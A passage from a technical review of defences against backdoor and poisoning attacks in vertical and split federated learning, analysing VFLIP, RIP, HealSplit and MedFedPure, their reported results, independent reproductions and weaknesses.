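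The benchmark's eight defences did not include RVFR or CoPur. Zhao and colleagues criticise the defences designed for vertical learning because all those they reviewed need clean reference embeddings, which a server doesn't have when it trains with outsiders. The criticism also applies to CoPur if someone uses it for vertical learning instead of guarded sensors. RVFR was designed to work without clean references and needs only most samples to be clean, so including it would have been informative.

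## Rebuilding one participant's embedding from the others

RVFR and CoPur search for a complete joined vector that fits the learned surface, without deciding outright which participant lied. VFLIP, which Cho and colleagues designed to defend against backdoors in vertical learning, makes that decision first. At prediction time, the server estimates each participant's embedding from each of the others separately and compares these estimates with the embedding it received. It removes any embedding that fails most of these comparisons and rebuilds it from the rest.

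### Two attacks and the trace they leave

The VFLIP experiments use two attacks that put the trigger in different places. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BadVFL, in which the attacker puts the trigger in its own raw data, for example as a white square on its part of an image. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack in which the attacker adds a pattern of numbers directly to its embedding, at the positions that vary most between samples. In both attacks, the attacker starts with one sample that it knows belongs to the target class and uses the gradients from the server to find more samples from that class. Both papers report average success rates above 90 per cent with 1 per cent of the training samples poisoned.

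The attacker also wants the top model to rely only on the trigger. In BadVFL, the attacker replaces its features for a target-class sample with those of a randomly chosen sample before adding the trigger, so that only the trigger in its data is associated with the label. In VILLAIN, the attacker raises its learning rate before planting the trigger, which makes the top model depend more on the attacker's embeddings.

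Both attacks follow the usual pattern for vertical learning. The attacker adds the trigger only to target-class samples in training, and to samples from other classes at prediction time. Suppose the target class is "airplane". In training, the trigger always appears with embeddings of an airplane from the other participants. At prediction time, the attacker adds it to a picture of a dog, so it appears with embeddings of a dog, which never happened in training. A network that learns from the poisoned embeddings which values go together can still recognise this combination as unusual, because even if it learned the trigger perfectly, it learned to associate the trigger with airplanes.

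### Training the masked autoencoder

The server first trains the vertical model as usual. It keeps the embeddings from the last epoch (the final pass over the training data) and standardises them so that each dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then trains a masked autoencoder on them. The encoder and decoder each have three fully connected layers.

This training alternates between two tasks. In the first, "N-1 to 1", the server blanks out the embedding of a randomly chosen participant i, and the network predicts it from the other N − 1. In the second, "1 to 1", the server picks two participants, i and j, and blanks out every embedding except j's, from which the network predicts i's. Both tasks minimise ‖ĥᵢ − hᵢ‖₂, the distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one, and ignore the network's output for the other participants. The server also blanks out a random 10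 per cent of the input so that predictions don't depend on a few values.

Because the network doesn't receive the embedding it is predicting, it can't simply learn to copy a trigger from input to output.

### From scores to a vote

When a new input arrives, the server blanks out everything except participant j's embedding and runs the network. The anomaly score measures how badly j's embedding predicts i's:

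s(j→i) = ‖ĥ(j→i) − hᵢ‖₂

One run gives j's predictions for everyone, so N runs produce all N(N − 1) scores. The server compares each score with a threshold for participant i,

tᵢ = μᵢ + ρσᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of i's scores on the training embeddings. Cho and colleagues set ρ to 2 on four datasets and 2.5 on the fifth. Each score above tᵢ counts as one vote against i, and the server treats i's embedding as malicious if the votes exceed N/2. (The participants take no part in the vote. The server calculates all of it from what they sent.)

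In the earlier example of the mall, the bank and the video platform, suppose the bank's scores in training have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so its threshold is 6. The bank then sends a triggered embedding that lies 9 away from the prediction based on the mall's data and 7 away from the one based on the video platform's. Both exceed the threshold, so the bank gets two votes, which is more than 3/2, and the server removes its embedding. The false embedding also produces bad predictions of the other two embeddings, so the mall and the video platform may each get one vote, but one is not enough for removal.

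The server then blanks out the bank's part and runs the network again. It replaces all the embeddings, including the honest ones, with the network's output and passes the result to the top model. It does this even when it has flagged nobody.

That last step has a drawback because of how the network is trained. Both exercises measure the error only on an embedding withheld from the network, so it is never trained to reproduce one it receives as input. Its output for the mall is mostly a guess from the other participants' data, even when the mall's own embedding is available and uncorrupted. Information that only the mall has may therefore not reach the top model. How much this matters depends on how far the participants' data overlap.

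### How many votes are needed

Removing a participant requires more than N/2 votes against it, but at most N − 1 votes can count, so the threshold is hard to meet in small systems.

| Participants | Possible votes against one | Votes needed | Attackers, if fewer than half | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
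| 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

With two participants, the server can never flag anyone. With four, it can flag an attacker only if the comparisons with all three others count against that attacker. With eight participants and three colluders, the server can't expect the colluders' embeddings to count against one another, because they insert their triggers together in training and the network learns to associate them. All five comparisons with honest participants must therefore count against an attacker. In general, when there are as many attackers as an honest majority permits, a single missed comparison lets an attacker escape detection. If each comparison caught 90 per cent of triggered embeddings independently of the others, all five would catch only 59 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, since an obvious trigger will tend to fail every comparison.

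If a participant's data contain no information about the attacker's data, the network can do no better than predict the attacker's average embedding for every input. The resulting score exceeds the threshold only if the trigger moves the embedding unusually far from that average, so the vote may miss a small trigger even if every other comparison detects it.

In return, the rule protects honest participants, because colluders who make up less than half the group can't get anyone removed by themselves. For example, three colluders among eight would also need two mistaken votes from honest comparisons.

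### Results in the original experiments

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP on three ten-class image datasets (CIFAR10, CINIC10 and Imagenette), five classes of NUS-WIDE, and Bank Marketing, a two-class set of telemarketing records. They tested one attacker among four participants and three colluding attackers among eight, averaging five runs per experiment. The single attacker either knew the training labels or had to infer them; the colluding attackers always knew them. The case with known labels is probably more relevant, because label inference has become very accurate. In *HASSLE*, He and Chang (2025) identified members of the target class with 100 per cent precision in two-party systems, starting from one known example.

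The table averages results over the two attacks and, for the single attacker, also over the results with and without labels. All figures are percentages, given first without a defence and then with VFLIP.

| Dataset | Attack success, 1 of 4 | Clean accuracy, 1 of 4 | Attack success, 3 of 8 | Clean accuracy, 3 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 78.7 → 6.4 | 76.6 → 74.9 | 99.7 → 6.9 | 73.1 → 69.5 |
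| CINIC10 | 74.1 → 6.2 | 63.8 → 62.2 | 99.9 → 3.8 | 60.2 → 57.3 |
| Imagenette | 86.8 → 5.7 | 74.0 → 71.5 | 99.2 → 3.0 | 70.7 → 66.8 |
| NUS-WIDE | 90.5 → 8.9 | 83.1 → 80.8 | 99.9 → 11.0 | 82.3 → 79.6 |
| Bank Marketing | 66.3 → 9.5 | 93.8 → 91.0 | 100.0 → 17.4 | 93.6 → 90.6 |

The paper reports that VFLIP cut average attack success from 84.4 to 7.57 per cent. Its detailed results give slightly different averages, falling from 79.3 to 7.3 per cent with one attacker and from 99.7 to 8.4 per cent with three. VFLIP had the lowest attack success in all 30 comparisons with four general-purpose defences. Clean accuracy fell by about 2.2 percentage points with one attacker and 3.2 with three.

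As with RVFR, the paper doesn't report how often triggered inputs received the right label. We can infer this for Bank Marketing, which has only two classes, because a triggered input that doesn't get the attacker's label must get the correct one. With one attacker among four participants, about 90 per cent of triggered inputs got the right label, close to the 91 per cent accuracy on clean inputs. This is good evidence of recovery on this dataset, but it doesn't show whether rebuilding the bad embedding works better than removing it. We can't make the same inference for the image datasets, which have more classes, because an input can avoid the attacker's label and still be misclassified.

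Cho and colleagues also varied the poisoning budget from 10 to 90 per cent, presumably of the target-class samples, which made little difference to VFLIP. They then varied the size of VILLAIN's trigger from 0.1 to 4.5, against a usual setting of 3 or 4. A small trigger changes the embedding less and should go undetected by the vote more often, but VFLIP still worked at sizes below 2. They attribute this to the final reconstruction, which removes much of a trigger even when the vote misses it. This fits the training procedure, because little of the trigger gets through if the network's output for the attacker depends mostly on the other participants. The same dependence lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

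Training with the "1 to 1" masking exercise alone did nearly as well as training with both exercises in most tests, although on Imagenette BadVFL succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time when the attacker had labels, compared with 1.3 per cent for both. Training with "N-1 to 1" alone sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. On Imagenette, accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to between 25 and 41 per cent. On Bank Marketing (whose label the paper appears to have swapped with that of NUS-WIDE), it fell to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. This is probably because the vote relies on predictions from a single embedding, which the network would not have been trained to make.

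### Poisoning the autoencoder

An attacker who knows how VFLIP works might try to train the autoencoder to treat the trigger as normal. Cho and colleagues tested an attacker who also adds the trigger to samples of other classes in the last epoch, with probability η. The autoencoder trains on the resulting embeddings, so it learns that the trigger can appear with dogs as well as airplanes, and the anomaly scores fall.

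But the top model is also still learning in the last epoch, so when it receives triggered samples labeled "dog", it begins to unlearn the link between the trigger and "airplane". As η rose, the attack succeeded slightly more often against VFLIP but much less often against an undefended system. The attacker destroyed much of its own backdoor before it could make the autoencoder accept the trigger.

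This is a real obstacle for this kind of attack, and it arises because the server trains both networks on the same embeddings. However, the test covers only attempts to corrupt the autoencoder, not an attacker who leaves it alone and looks for embeddings that pass the vote and still change the prediction.

### Corruption that lies close to the surface

The same detector can protect collaborative inference. In *RIP*, a short follow-up, Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a masked autoencoder in advance and used the vote against two prediction-time attacks. One was CoPur's feature-flipping attack. In the other, LR-BA, the attacker uses a few labelled examples to train its own network to predict labels from its embeddings. The attacker then takes the average embedding of the target class and adjusts it until that network predicts the target label with high confidence.

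They found that CoPur was vulnerable to LR-BA in most scenarios. Their explanation is that corruption close to the learned surface can survive CoPur's purification. An LR-BA embedding starts out as a typical airplane embedding, so little about it looks wrong in isolation, and it stands out only because the other participants' embeddings represent a dog.

In the previous section's example of the line through (0.1, 0.1, 1), the third participant sent 20 instead of 2, and the block-norm method accepted the false value. Voting can correct this error because it counts disagreements without adding up their sizes. The first two values each predict 2 for the third participant, so if the difference of 18 is above the threshold, there are two votes against the 20 and the server replaces it with 2. Counting disagreements is close to CoPur's original goal of counting corrupted blocks.

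The vote compares participants' embeddings in pairs, so it misses any inconsistency that shows up only when the server considers three or more together. Two colluders among three participants also defeat it. For example, if all three values should be equal and the server receives (2, 20, 20), it removes the honest 2 and rebuilds it as 20. Neither VFLIP nor RIP has an error bound like CoPur's.

Cho and colleagues report that RIP raised robust accuracy by an average factor of 18 over no defence. This factor depends heavily on the starting accuracy (a rise from 4 to 72 per cent, for example, is 18-fold), and it is less informative than the comparison with CoPur. The group that designed the competing method made that comparison.

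### VFLIP in other researchers' tests

Three papers from 2026 used VFLIP as a baseline, and it did worse in all of them than in the original experiments.

Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, tested five attacks on four image datasets with one attacker among four participants. Averaged over the 20 combinations, VFLIP reduced attack success from 73 to 14 per cent but also lowered accuracy from 78 to 73 per cent. It was clearly the best of the existing defences, but its accuracy loss was about twice as large as in the original tests. Dou and colleagues attribute this to VFLIP often mistaking honest embeddings for poisoned ones. With three attackers among eight participants on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 21 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 8 per cent in Cho and colleagues' experiments. One of the five attacks was adaptive, but it was adapted to SecureSplit, so these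 figures don't show what an attacker could do by targeting VFLIP.

VFLIP did worse in *ProtoGuard-SL* (Shui, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It left attack success at 27 to 39 per cent on CIFAR-10, Bank Marketing and the street-number images of SVHN, and lowered accuracy by about 10 points. *ProtoGuard-SL* used a trigger magnitude of 1, compared with 4 in SecureSplit, which may have made triggers harder to detect. That explanation would conflict with the finding that VFLIP works well against small triggers.

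Neither test is neutral, because the two papers share an author and each presents a competing defence. Those defences reduced average attack success to between 5 and 6 per cent. (Both papers also test a different attack with the name BadVFL, which comes from *BadVFL* (2023) by Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro.) On CIFAR-10 with one attacker among four participants, VILLAIN's success rate against VFLIP was about 3 per cent in the original VFLIP paper, 17 in SecureSplit and 35 in ProtoGuard-SL. These results vary so widely that the details of the training set-up probably matter as much as the method.

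The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, which does not introduce a competing defence, reports by far the worst results for VFLIP. The table gives percentages without a defence and then with VFLIP, averaged over nine attacks and all target classes. The fourth column shows the average attack success of a useless model that gives every input the same label.

| Dataset (parties, classes) | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success with one label for everything | Triggered inputs classified correctly |
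|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (16, 4) | 63.7 → 18.7 | 37.3 → 30.6 | 25.0 | 48.2 → 17.6 |
| KUHAR (2, 18) | 62.8 → 0.3 | 20.5 → 6.2 | 5.6 | 27.2 → 0.3 |
| PTB-XL (3, 5) | 41.9 → 5.1 | 49.5 → 24.4 | 20.0 | 27.8 → 6.8 |
| Vehicle (2, 3) | 83.7 → 22.4 | 73.7 → 33.6 | 33.3 | 35.7 → 21.3 |
| NUSWIDE (5, 2) | 78.1 → 41.9 | 82.8 → 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.4 → 41.9 |

VFLIP lowered attack success on all five datasets, but triggered inputs also got the right label less often than with no defence. The figures with VFLIP are close to those of the useless model, and on NUSWIDE the accuracy is the same with and without triggers. Most likely, the autoencoder's output was so poor that the top model could no longer tell most inputs apart.

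Several things could have caused this. KUHAR and Vehicle have only two parties, so the published vote could never flag anyone and the server would just pass every input through the autoencoder. The benchmark's datasets also divide naturally between parties, whereas Cho and colleagues cut single images into pieces, and neighbouring pieces of an image are easy to predict from each other. If the network rebuilds honest embeddings mostly from other participants' data, accuracy should fall most when the participants' data have little in common. That can't be the whole explanation, because VFLIP kept about 81 per cent accuracy in the original experiments on NUS-WIDE, which combines image features with text. The failure resembles the result of the original ablation in which the autoencoder was trained with only one exercise, so something may also have gone wrong in training the network.

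Zhao and colleagues object that defences for vertical learning need clean reference embeddings. This is too strong for VFLIP, whose autoencoder trains on poisoned ones. The operator does need an autoencoder that preserves accuracy, but can check this before deployment on ordinary labelled test data. That test would reveal a collapse in accuracy like the one in the benchmark, even if the operator knew nothing about the attack.

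## Generating substitutes for poisoned embeddings in split federated learning

CoPur and VFLIP can estimate a corrupted embedding because the other participants have data about the same sample. In split federated learning, only one participant has data about each sample, so the server has nothing to rebuild the embedding from. It can still replace the embedding with a generated one during training.

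HealSplit is the most developed attempt to generate substitutes for poisoned embeddings in split federated learning. Xie and Lyu released it in November 2025 and published it at AAAI in March 2026. The server looks for poisoned embeddings by checking how each embedding connects to others in a graph. It trains a generator on the embeddings that pass and replaces those that fail with generated ones. Another network, the consistency validation student, checks each substitute before the server uses it.

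### Finding poisoned embeddings with a graph

Attackers tend to apply the same recipe to all their samples, so Xie and Lyu expect poisoned embeddings to lie close to each other and far from clean ones. To find such groups, the server pools the K embeddings it has received from all participants and treats each as a node. It links embeddings z_k and z_j only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, and gives the link a weight

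W_kj = exp(−‖z_k − z_j‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is the median distance between pairs in the graph. The weight is close to 1 for near-identical embeddings, about 0.61 at distance σ and about 0.01 at 3σ. Requiring both to be neighbours matters because even a remote embedding has some nearest neighbours, but they usually have closer neighbours of their own. A lone outlier therefore ends up with few links or none.

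The server then computes a topological anomaly score with personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. Imagine someone walking around the graph. At each step the walker follows a random link with probability α, or otherwise jumps to a node drawn from a fixed distribution v. The score r_k reflects how often the walker visits node k, and the server computes it by repeating

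r_k ← α Σ r_w/d_w + (1 − α)v_k

where the sum covers the neighbours w of k, and d_w is the number of links w has. The scores start at 1/(d_k + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a low anomaly score is the suspicious one.

Whether this finds a poisoned cluster depends on v. Suppose 10 of 100 embeddings are poisoned and linked only to each other, and α is 0.85. If v gives every node the same 0.01, a tenth of the walker's jumps land in the cluster, and it can leave only by jumping, so the poisoned nodes average 0.01, the same as the rest. A lone outlier gets only 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015, so it stands out. To give the cluster a low score, the server would have to concentrate v on embeddings it already trusts, or stop after a few steps, while the scores still reflect their starting values, which are lowest for nodes with many neighbours, as in a dense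 cluster. Xie and Lyu describe v as "personalized" but don't explain how they choose it.

The edges also depend only on the embeddings, not on their labels. If a participant sends a true embedding of a handwritten 7 with the label 8, the embedding will still sit among those of other 7s, so the graph gives little reason to flag it.

### The adaptive threshold

The server has to decide how low a score is too low. It smooths the scores into a density curve,

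f(r) = (1/Kh) Σ 𝒦((r − r_k)/h)

where 𝒦 is a bell-shaped Gaussian curve and h sets its width. If poisoned and clean embeddings have different scores, the curve has two humps with a valley between them. The threshold is

T = min(the r at which f is lowest, Q_ρ)

where Q_ρ is the score below which ρ per cent of the embeddings fall. The server flags everything below T. (The search for the lowest point presumably covers only the range between the humps, since a density curve is lower still at its outer ends.)

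The second term lets the server flag at most about ρ per cent of embeddings. This protects honest participants if there is no attack and the valley arose by chance. But if a fifth of the participants poison everything they send, ρ has to be at least 20 for the server to flag all of it. Xie and Lyu say their method needs no manual tuning of the kind Krum requires, yet ρ is a guess about the malicious share, much like Krum's f.

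### Generating and checking a substitute

The server trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the embeddings it did not flag. A GAN is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into an artificial embedding z̃, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an embedding is real. Their losses are

L_D = −E[log D(z)] − E[log(1 − D(z̃))]

L_G = −E[log D(z̃)]

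where z is an unflagged embedding and E is the average over many samples. The discriminator's loss falls when it gives real embeddings high probabilities and artificial ones low probabilities. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes its output for real, from 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 to 0.7 at 0.5.

The generator receives no label, so the server can't make it generate a 7. If ten classes are equally common, about one candidate in ten will be a 7. The generator also trains only on embeddings from the current round, and Xie and Lyu acknowledge that so little data can lead to nonsensical outputs. The student therefore classifies each candidate, and the server accepts it only if the student's confidence is high and its predicted class matches the label.

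This check probably makes the substitutes less varied than real data. An untidy 7 that looks a little like a 1 is useful for training, but the student is likely to give it low confidence and reject it. Losing such examples may matter little for handwritten digits but more for skin lesions, where doctors need help with the borderline cases.

Substitution can make a falsely labelled example usable by changing the embedding to fit the label. If the server replaces the embedding of the 7 labelled 8 with a generated embedding of an 8, the embedding and label match. The server loses the real 7 that an honest participant would have labelled correctly, but it can train on the new pair. This works only if the server flags the original embedding.

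### Two teachers for the student

The student learns by distillation, which means it trains to imitate the output probabilities of another network, called a teacher. HealSplit uses two teachers. The "Vanilla Teacher" is a small four-layer network that is supposed to show the student what clean embeddings look like. The "Anomaly-Influence Debiasing Teacher" (AD teacher) has the same architecture as the server's part of the main model and learns to predict three things at once: whether an embedding is poisoned, which participant sent it, and which class it belongs to.

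The AD teacher is meant to prevent misleading patterns from spreading between these tasks. For example, if participant 3 sends most of the poisoned data and most of that data is labeled 7, a network might learn to treat every 7 as poisoned. HealSplit therefore measures how the tasks interact during training and adjusts how much each contributes.

The server first computes a gradient interaction score for each pair of labels from two tasks, such as "poisoned" from task a and "participant 3" from task b. The score is the cosine of the angle between the gradients that the two labels produce in the shared weights. A score of 1 means the same change in the weights helps with both labels, and −1 means that helping one hurts the other. With ten participants and ten digits, the scores form two tables, each with two rows and ten columns.

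The server combines each table, G, with the topological scores:

M = (1 − β) Eᵀ (I − βP)⁻¹ F, where P = RowNorm(R ⊙ (E G Fᵀ))

E and F are tables of zeros and ones that record each embedding's label in the first and second task, so E G Fᵀ assigns an interaction score to every pair of embeddings. R is a matrix of topological scores, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, RowNorm rescales each row to sum to 1, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + βP + β²P² + …, so it sums influence over paths of every length through the graph. With β = 0.5, a direct link has weight 0.25 and a path of two links has weight 0.125. The outer Eᵀ and F then collect the results by label.

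The AD teacher's loss for one embedding is

L_a + λ_b M_ab L_b + λ_c M_ac L_c

where L_a, L_b and L_c are its errors on the three tasks, M_ab and M_ac are the entries of M for that embedding's labels, and λ_b and λ_c are fixed weights. If the entry for "poisoned" and "participant 3" is 0.6 and the entry for "clean" and "participant 5" is 0.2, an error in identifying the sender counts three times as much in the first case.

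The student's loss for one embedding is

L_a + λ_b L_b + μL_VS + ηL_IS

L_VS uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the student's output probabilities are from the Vanilla Teacher's, and L_IS does the same for the AD teacher. Before computing each divergence, the server divides the networks' raw outputs by a temperature τ. A high temperature makes the probabilities less extreme, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher assigns relatively high probability. A factor of τ² offsets the smaller gradients this produces.

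The weights μ and η change during training so that neither teacher dominates:

μ_t = m μ_{t−1} + (1 − m) s(κ(L_VS − L_IS)/(L_VS + L_IS + ε))

Here m controls how slowly the weight changes, κ controls how strongly it reacts, and s is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula for η is the same with L_VS and L_IS swapped. These updates give more weight to whichever teacher the student currently imitates worse. For example, if both weights are 0.5, m is 0.9, κ is 2, and the student is further from the Vanilla Teacher, with L_VS = 3 and L_IS = 1, then μ rises to 0.523 and η falls to 0.477.

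In these formulas, the student's loss has terms for detecting poison and identifying the sender but none for the class, even though the student is meant to check that a substitute belongs to the right class. The Vanilla Teacher's printed loss covers only poison detection. The student could learn about classes from the AD teacher, or b may be a misprint for c in the formula. Anyone reproducing HealSplit from the paper would have to decide which.

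### One flagged embedding, step by step

Suppose participant 3 is malicious. It alters an image of a 7, computes the embedding, alters that too, and sends it to the server with the correct label. The server adds the embedding to the graph. The embedding's mutual neighbours are all ones that participant 3 and an accomplice altered in the same way, and it gets a score of 0.002. This is below the valley in the density curve, which is at 0.005, so the server flags the embedding.

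The generator then produces candidates. The student classifies the first as a 4 with 95 per cent confidence, and the server rejects it because the label is wrong. The second comes out as a 7 with 55 per cent confidence, too low to accept. The third is a 7 with 97 per cent confidence. The server puts it in the batch in place of participant 3's embedding and trains the top model on it. (The cutoff for confidence is invented here, since Xie and Lyu don't give theirs.)

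The gradient that the server calculates for the generated 7 doesn't match the image that participant 3 holds. This hardly matters if participant 3 is malicious, but if the server has flagged an honest participant by mistake, that participant would be training on gradients for another participant's example, or for one that no participant holds. Xie and Lyu don't discuss this case.

### The reported results

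Xie and Lyu tested HealSplit with ten participants, two of them malicious, for 100 epochs on four image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and HAM10000 (skin lesions). They compared it with plain averaging and nine defences from ordinary federated learning, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. Of these, DnC was the strongest against the combined attacks. It uses principal component analysis to find and remove outlying updates.

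The table gives accuracy on MNIST in per cent.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | DnC | HealSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.90 | 96.66 | 97.27 | 97.17 |
| Inputs | 10.12 | 76.77 | 80.58 | 96.86 |
| First-layer weights | 44.74 | 15.91 | 82.18 | 95.99 |
| Embeddings | 96.90 | 71.62 | 95.33 | 96.75 |
| Labels | 79.23 | 82.95 | 80.43 | 96.72 |
| Inputs and embeddings | 9.19 | 70.48 | 76.34 | 93.88 |
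| Weights and embeddings | 68.22 | 76.20 | 78.82 | 92.44 |
| Labels and embeddings | 64.82 | 70.68 | 75.33 | 93.88 |

HealSplit's accuracy stayed above 92 per cent throughout. Under the combined attack on inputs and embeddings, it beat DnC by 17.5 points, while plain averaging fell to 9.19 per cent, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

The test of embedding poisoning alone provides little evidence about HealSplit, although HealSplit seems best designed for that attack. Plain averaging scored 96.90 per cent both with and without the attack, so there was no damage to repair, and HealSplit scored slightly lower. Adding the embedding attack to weight poisoning seemed to help plain averaging, which rose from 44.74 to 68.22 per cent, although the first figure varied by nearly 20 points between runs. Most of HealSplit's advantage comes from tests in which the attackers corrupted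 something else, either as well as the embeddings or instead of them.

Embedding poisoning may do little damage on its own in this setting. Wan and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10 with the same share of malicious clients. Corrupting only embeddings lowered accuracy by about 5 to 6 points, depending on which robust rule the server used. Under the median rule, corrupting only the first-layer weights lowered it by 22.7 points, and corrupting both lowered it by 37.9, more than the two separate losses combined. They attribute the difference to a mismatch between the two halves of the model. But they kept the embedding attack small to avoid detection, so it doesn't show the most damage an attacker could do.

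The comparison with the older rules may also be unfair. Xie and Lyu list the parameter for Krum and the trimmed mean as 10 and the malicious share as 20. If both are percentages, they set up the rules for one attacker among ten clients when there were two.

### What the ablations tested

Xie and Lyu removed parts of HealSplit in turn under the combined attack on inputs and embeddings. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

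| Version | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.88 | 84.11 | 53.87 | 72.27 |
| No adversarial mechanism | 92.74 | 82.59 | 51.55 | 70.40 |
| No Vanilla Teacher | 90.99 | 80.64 | 51.27 | 69.64 |
| No AD teacher | 87.34 | 75.17 | 46.40 | 63.20 |
| No distillation | 74.38 | 69.65 | 42.75 | 59.61 |

The quality of the check matters. Without distillation, accuracy on MNIST fell by 19.5 points to 74.38 per cent, below DnC's 76.34. A generator with a poorly trained checker was therefore no better than an ordinary defence that generates nothing. The AD teacher made a larger difference than the Vanilla Teacher on every dataset, which suggests that the gradient scores help.

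CIFAR-10 is a much harder test than MNIST, and 53.87 per cent is a modest result. The ablation doesn't include CIFAR-10 accuracy without an attack, so we can't tell how much of the error is damage that remains after HealSplit and how much is due to the difficulty of the task in this set-up.

Every version in the table replaces flagged embeddings. The most important version, which would drop them and train on the rest, is missing. With two malicious participants out of ten, dropping everything they sent would still leave about 48,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, which is plenty for learning to recognize digits. The experiments therefore show that the whole system works better than its baselines, but not whether the generated embeddings helped more than removing the bad ones alone.

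### A weaker performance in a second test

*TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026), from the same research group, tests HealSplit as a baseline for a new defence that returns to filtering instead of generating substitutes. The server identifies which classes are under attack and removes only the suspicious embeddings within them. The group made this change partly because it considered HealSplit's generator and its inspection of every embedding to require too much computation.

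The new test on MNIST used 100 participants, again with 20 per cent of them malicious. The table gives accuracy in per cent when all participants had similar data, with HealSplit's original result for comparison.

| Attack | HealSplit, original test | HealSplit, new test | Averaging, new test | Krum, new test | TOFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 96.86 | 91.28 | 10.73 | 91.96 | 92.92 |
| First-layer weights | 95.99 | 91.86 | 18.56 | 91.83 | 93.95 |
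| Embeddings | 96.75 | 93.59 | 91.87 | 77.91 | 95.35 |
| Labels | 96.72 | 67.17 | 60.02 | 89.80 | 92.69 |
| Inputs and embeddings | 93.88 | 80.34 | 10.69 | 78.90 | 85.81 |
| Weights and embeddings | 92.44 | 88.19 | 65.72 | 84.29 | 93.35 |
| Labels and embeddings | 93.88 | 49.53 | 43.01 | 78.45 | 83.70 |

HealSplit still worked well against several attacks, but its large lead over the older rules mostly disappeared. Against combined poisoning of inputs and embeddings, it beat Krum by 1.4 points, compared with 23.4 in the original test. Krum's result under weight poisoning rose from 15.91 to 91.83 per cent, which adds to the suspicion that the original settings put Krum at a disadvantage.

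HealSplit did worst against false labels. Its accuracy fell to 67.17 per cent with label poisoning alone and 49.53 per cent when the attackers altered embeddings too, only about 7 points above plain averaging in each case. One would expect this weakness from a graph that ignores labels, so the high score in the original test needs some other explanation. Perhaps training on false labels changed the malicious participants' first layers enough to make their embeddings look different.

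When each participant had its own mix of digits, HealSplit's accuracy against embedding poisoning alone fell from 93.59 to 80.86 per cent, below the 86.99 per cent of a simple trimmed mean. An honest participant with an unusual mix may produce a small separate group of embeddings, which HealSplit treats as a sign of poisoning. When participants' mixes differed and both inputs and embeddings were poisoned, accuracy fell from 89.79 per cent with 5 per cent of participants malicious to 73.79 per cent with 25 per cent malicious.

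Xie and colleagues had an interest in showing that their new method, TOFD, was better, but they also knew HealSplit better than any other group could and had no obvious reason to run it badly. TOFD outperformed HealSplit against every attack, so removing embeddings worked better than replacing them here. This still isn't the missing ablation, because the two methods also use different detectors.

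### When the detector misses

A detection error does more harm in HealSplit than in a system that only filters, because the generator trains on every unflagged embedding as if it were clean and so learns to imitate the poisoned ones the server missed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 embeddings are poisoned, and the server flags 100 of them and no clean ones. The generator's training set then has 900 embeddings, of which 100, or 11 per cent, are poisoned. If the generator reproduced this set faithfully, about 11 of every 100 substitutes it supplied would be poisoned, unless the student rejected them.

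The student may not reject substitutes that resemble poisoned embeddings, because the server has no independent record of which embeddings are poisoned. The "poisoned" and "clean" labels used to train the student and both teachers have to come from the same detector. If the detector misses a certain kind of poison, it labels those embeddings clean, and the student is then more likely to accept a substitute that resembles them.

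Xie and Lyu tested an adaptive attack that exploits this. The attacker adjusts its poisoned embeddings until their topological scores resemble those of clean ones, so they pass the detector and enter the training data for the generator and student. They report a noticeable drop in accuracy, but HealSplit still did better than the strongest existing defences across several datasets. That is encouraging, though the attacker imitated only the scores and didn't also choose embeddings that would steer the generator or that the student would accept.

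HealSplit comes with a theorem, but it gives little reassurance about any of this. It concerns the variance between participants, defined as the average squared distance between the gradient that one participant's data produce in the top model and the overall gradient. Xie and Lyu state that substitution multiplies this by

α²M²/(M + M̂)²

where α is now the malicious share of participants, M is the total number of clean samples and M̂ the total number of poisoned ones. The factor is never above 1, so the participants' gradients become more alike.

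The theorem assumes that every participant has the same proportion of clean samples. This contradicts the threat model, in which honest participants send only clean samples and malicious ones do not. The formula also gives a factor of zero when no participants are malicious, which would mean that honest participants with different data produce identical gradients. Low variance doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since gradients can agree with each other and still point in the wrong direction.

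### Purifying inputs with a diffusion model

Substitutes like HealSplit's can't help a hospital at prediction time, because the hospital has no label to match them to. *MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a generative model that starts from the suspicious input. The participant runs this defence at prediction time on scans that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong diagnosis. Here the hospital is honest and the scan is corrupted, so the method doesn't protect a server that receives false values from a malicious participant.

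A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches of clean images, and the system flags images that it reconstructs badly. The flagged images go to a diffusion model. This model adds random noise to an image x₀,

x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step t rises to 1,000. A network that has learned to remove noise from clean images then reverses the process. With the paper's noise schedule, 100 steps keep about 95 per cent of the image's strength and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. In the main test the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the noise drowns out the change, but the shape of a tumour should survive.

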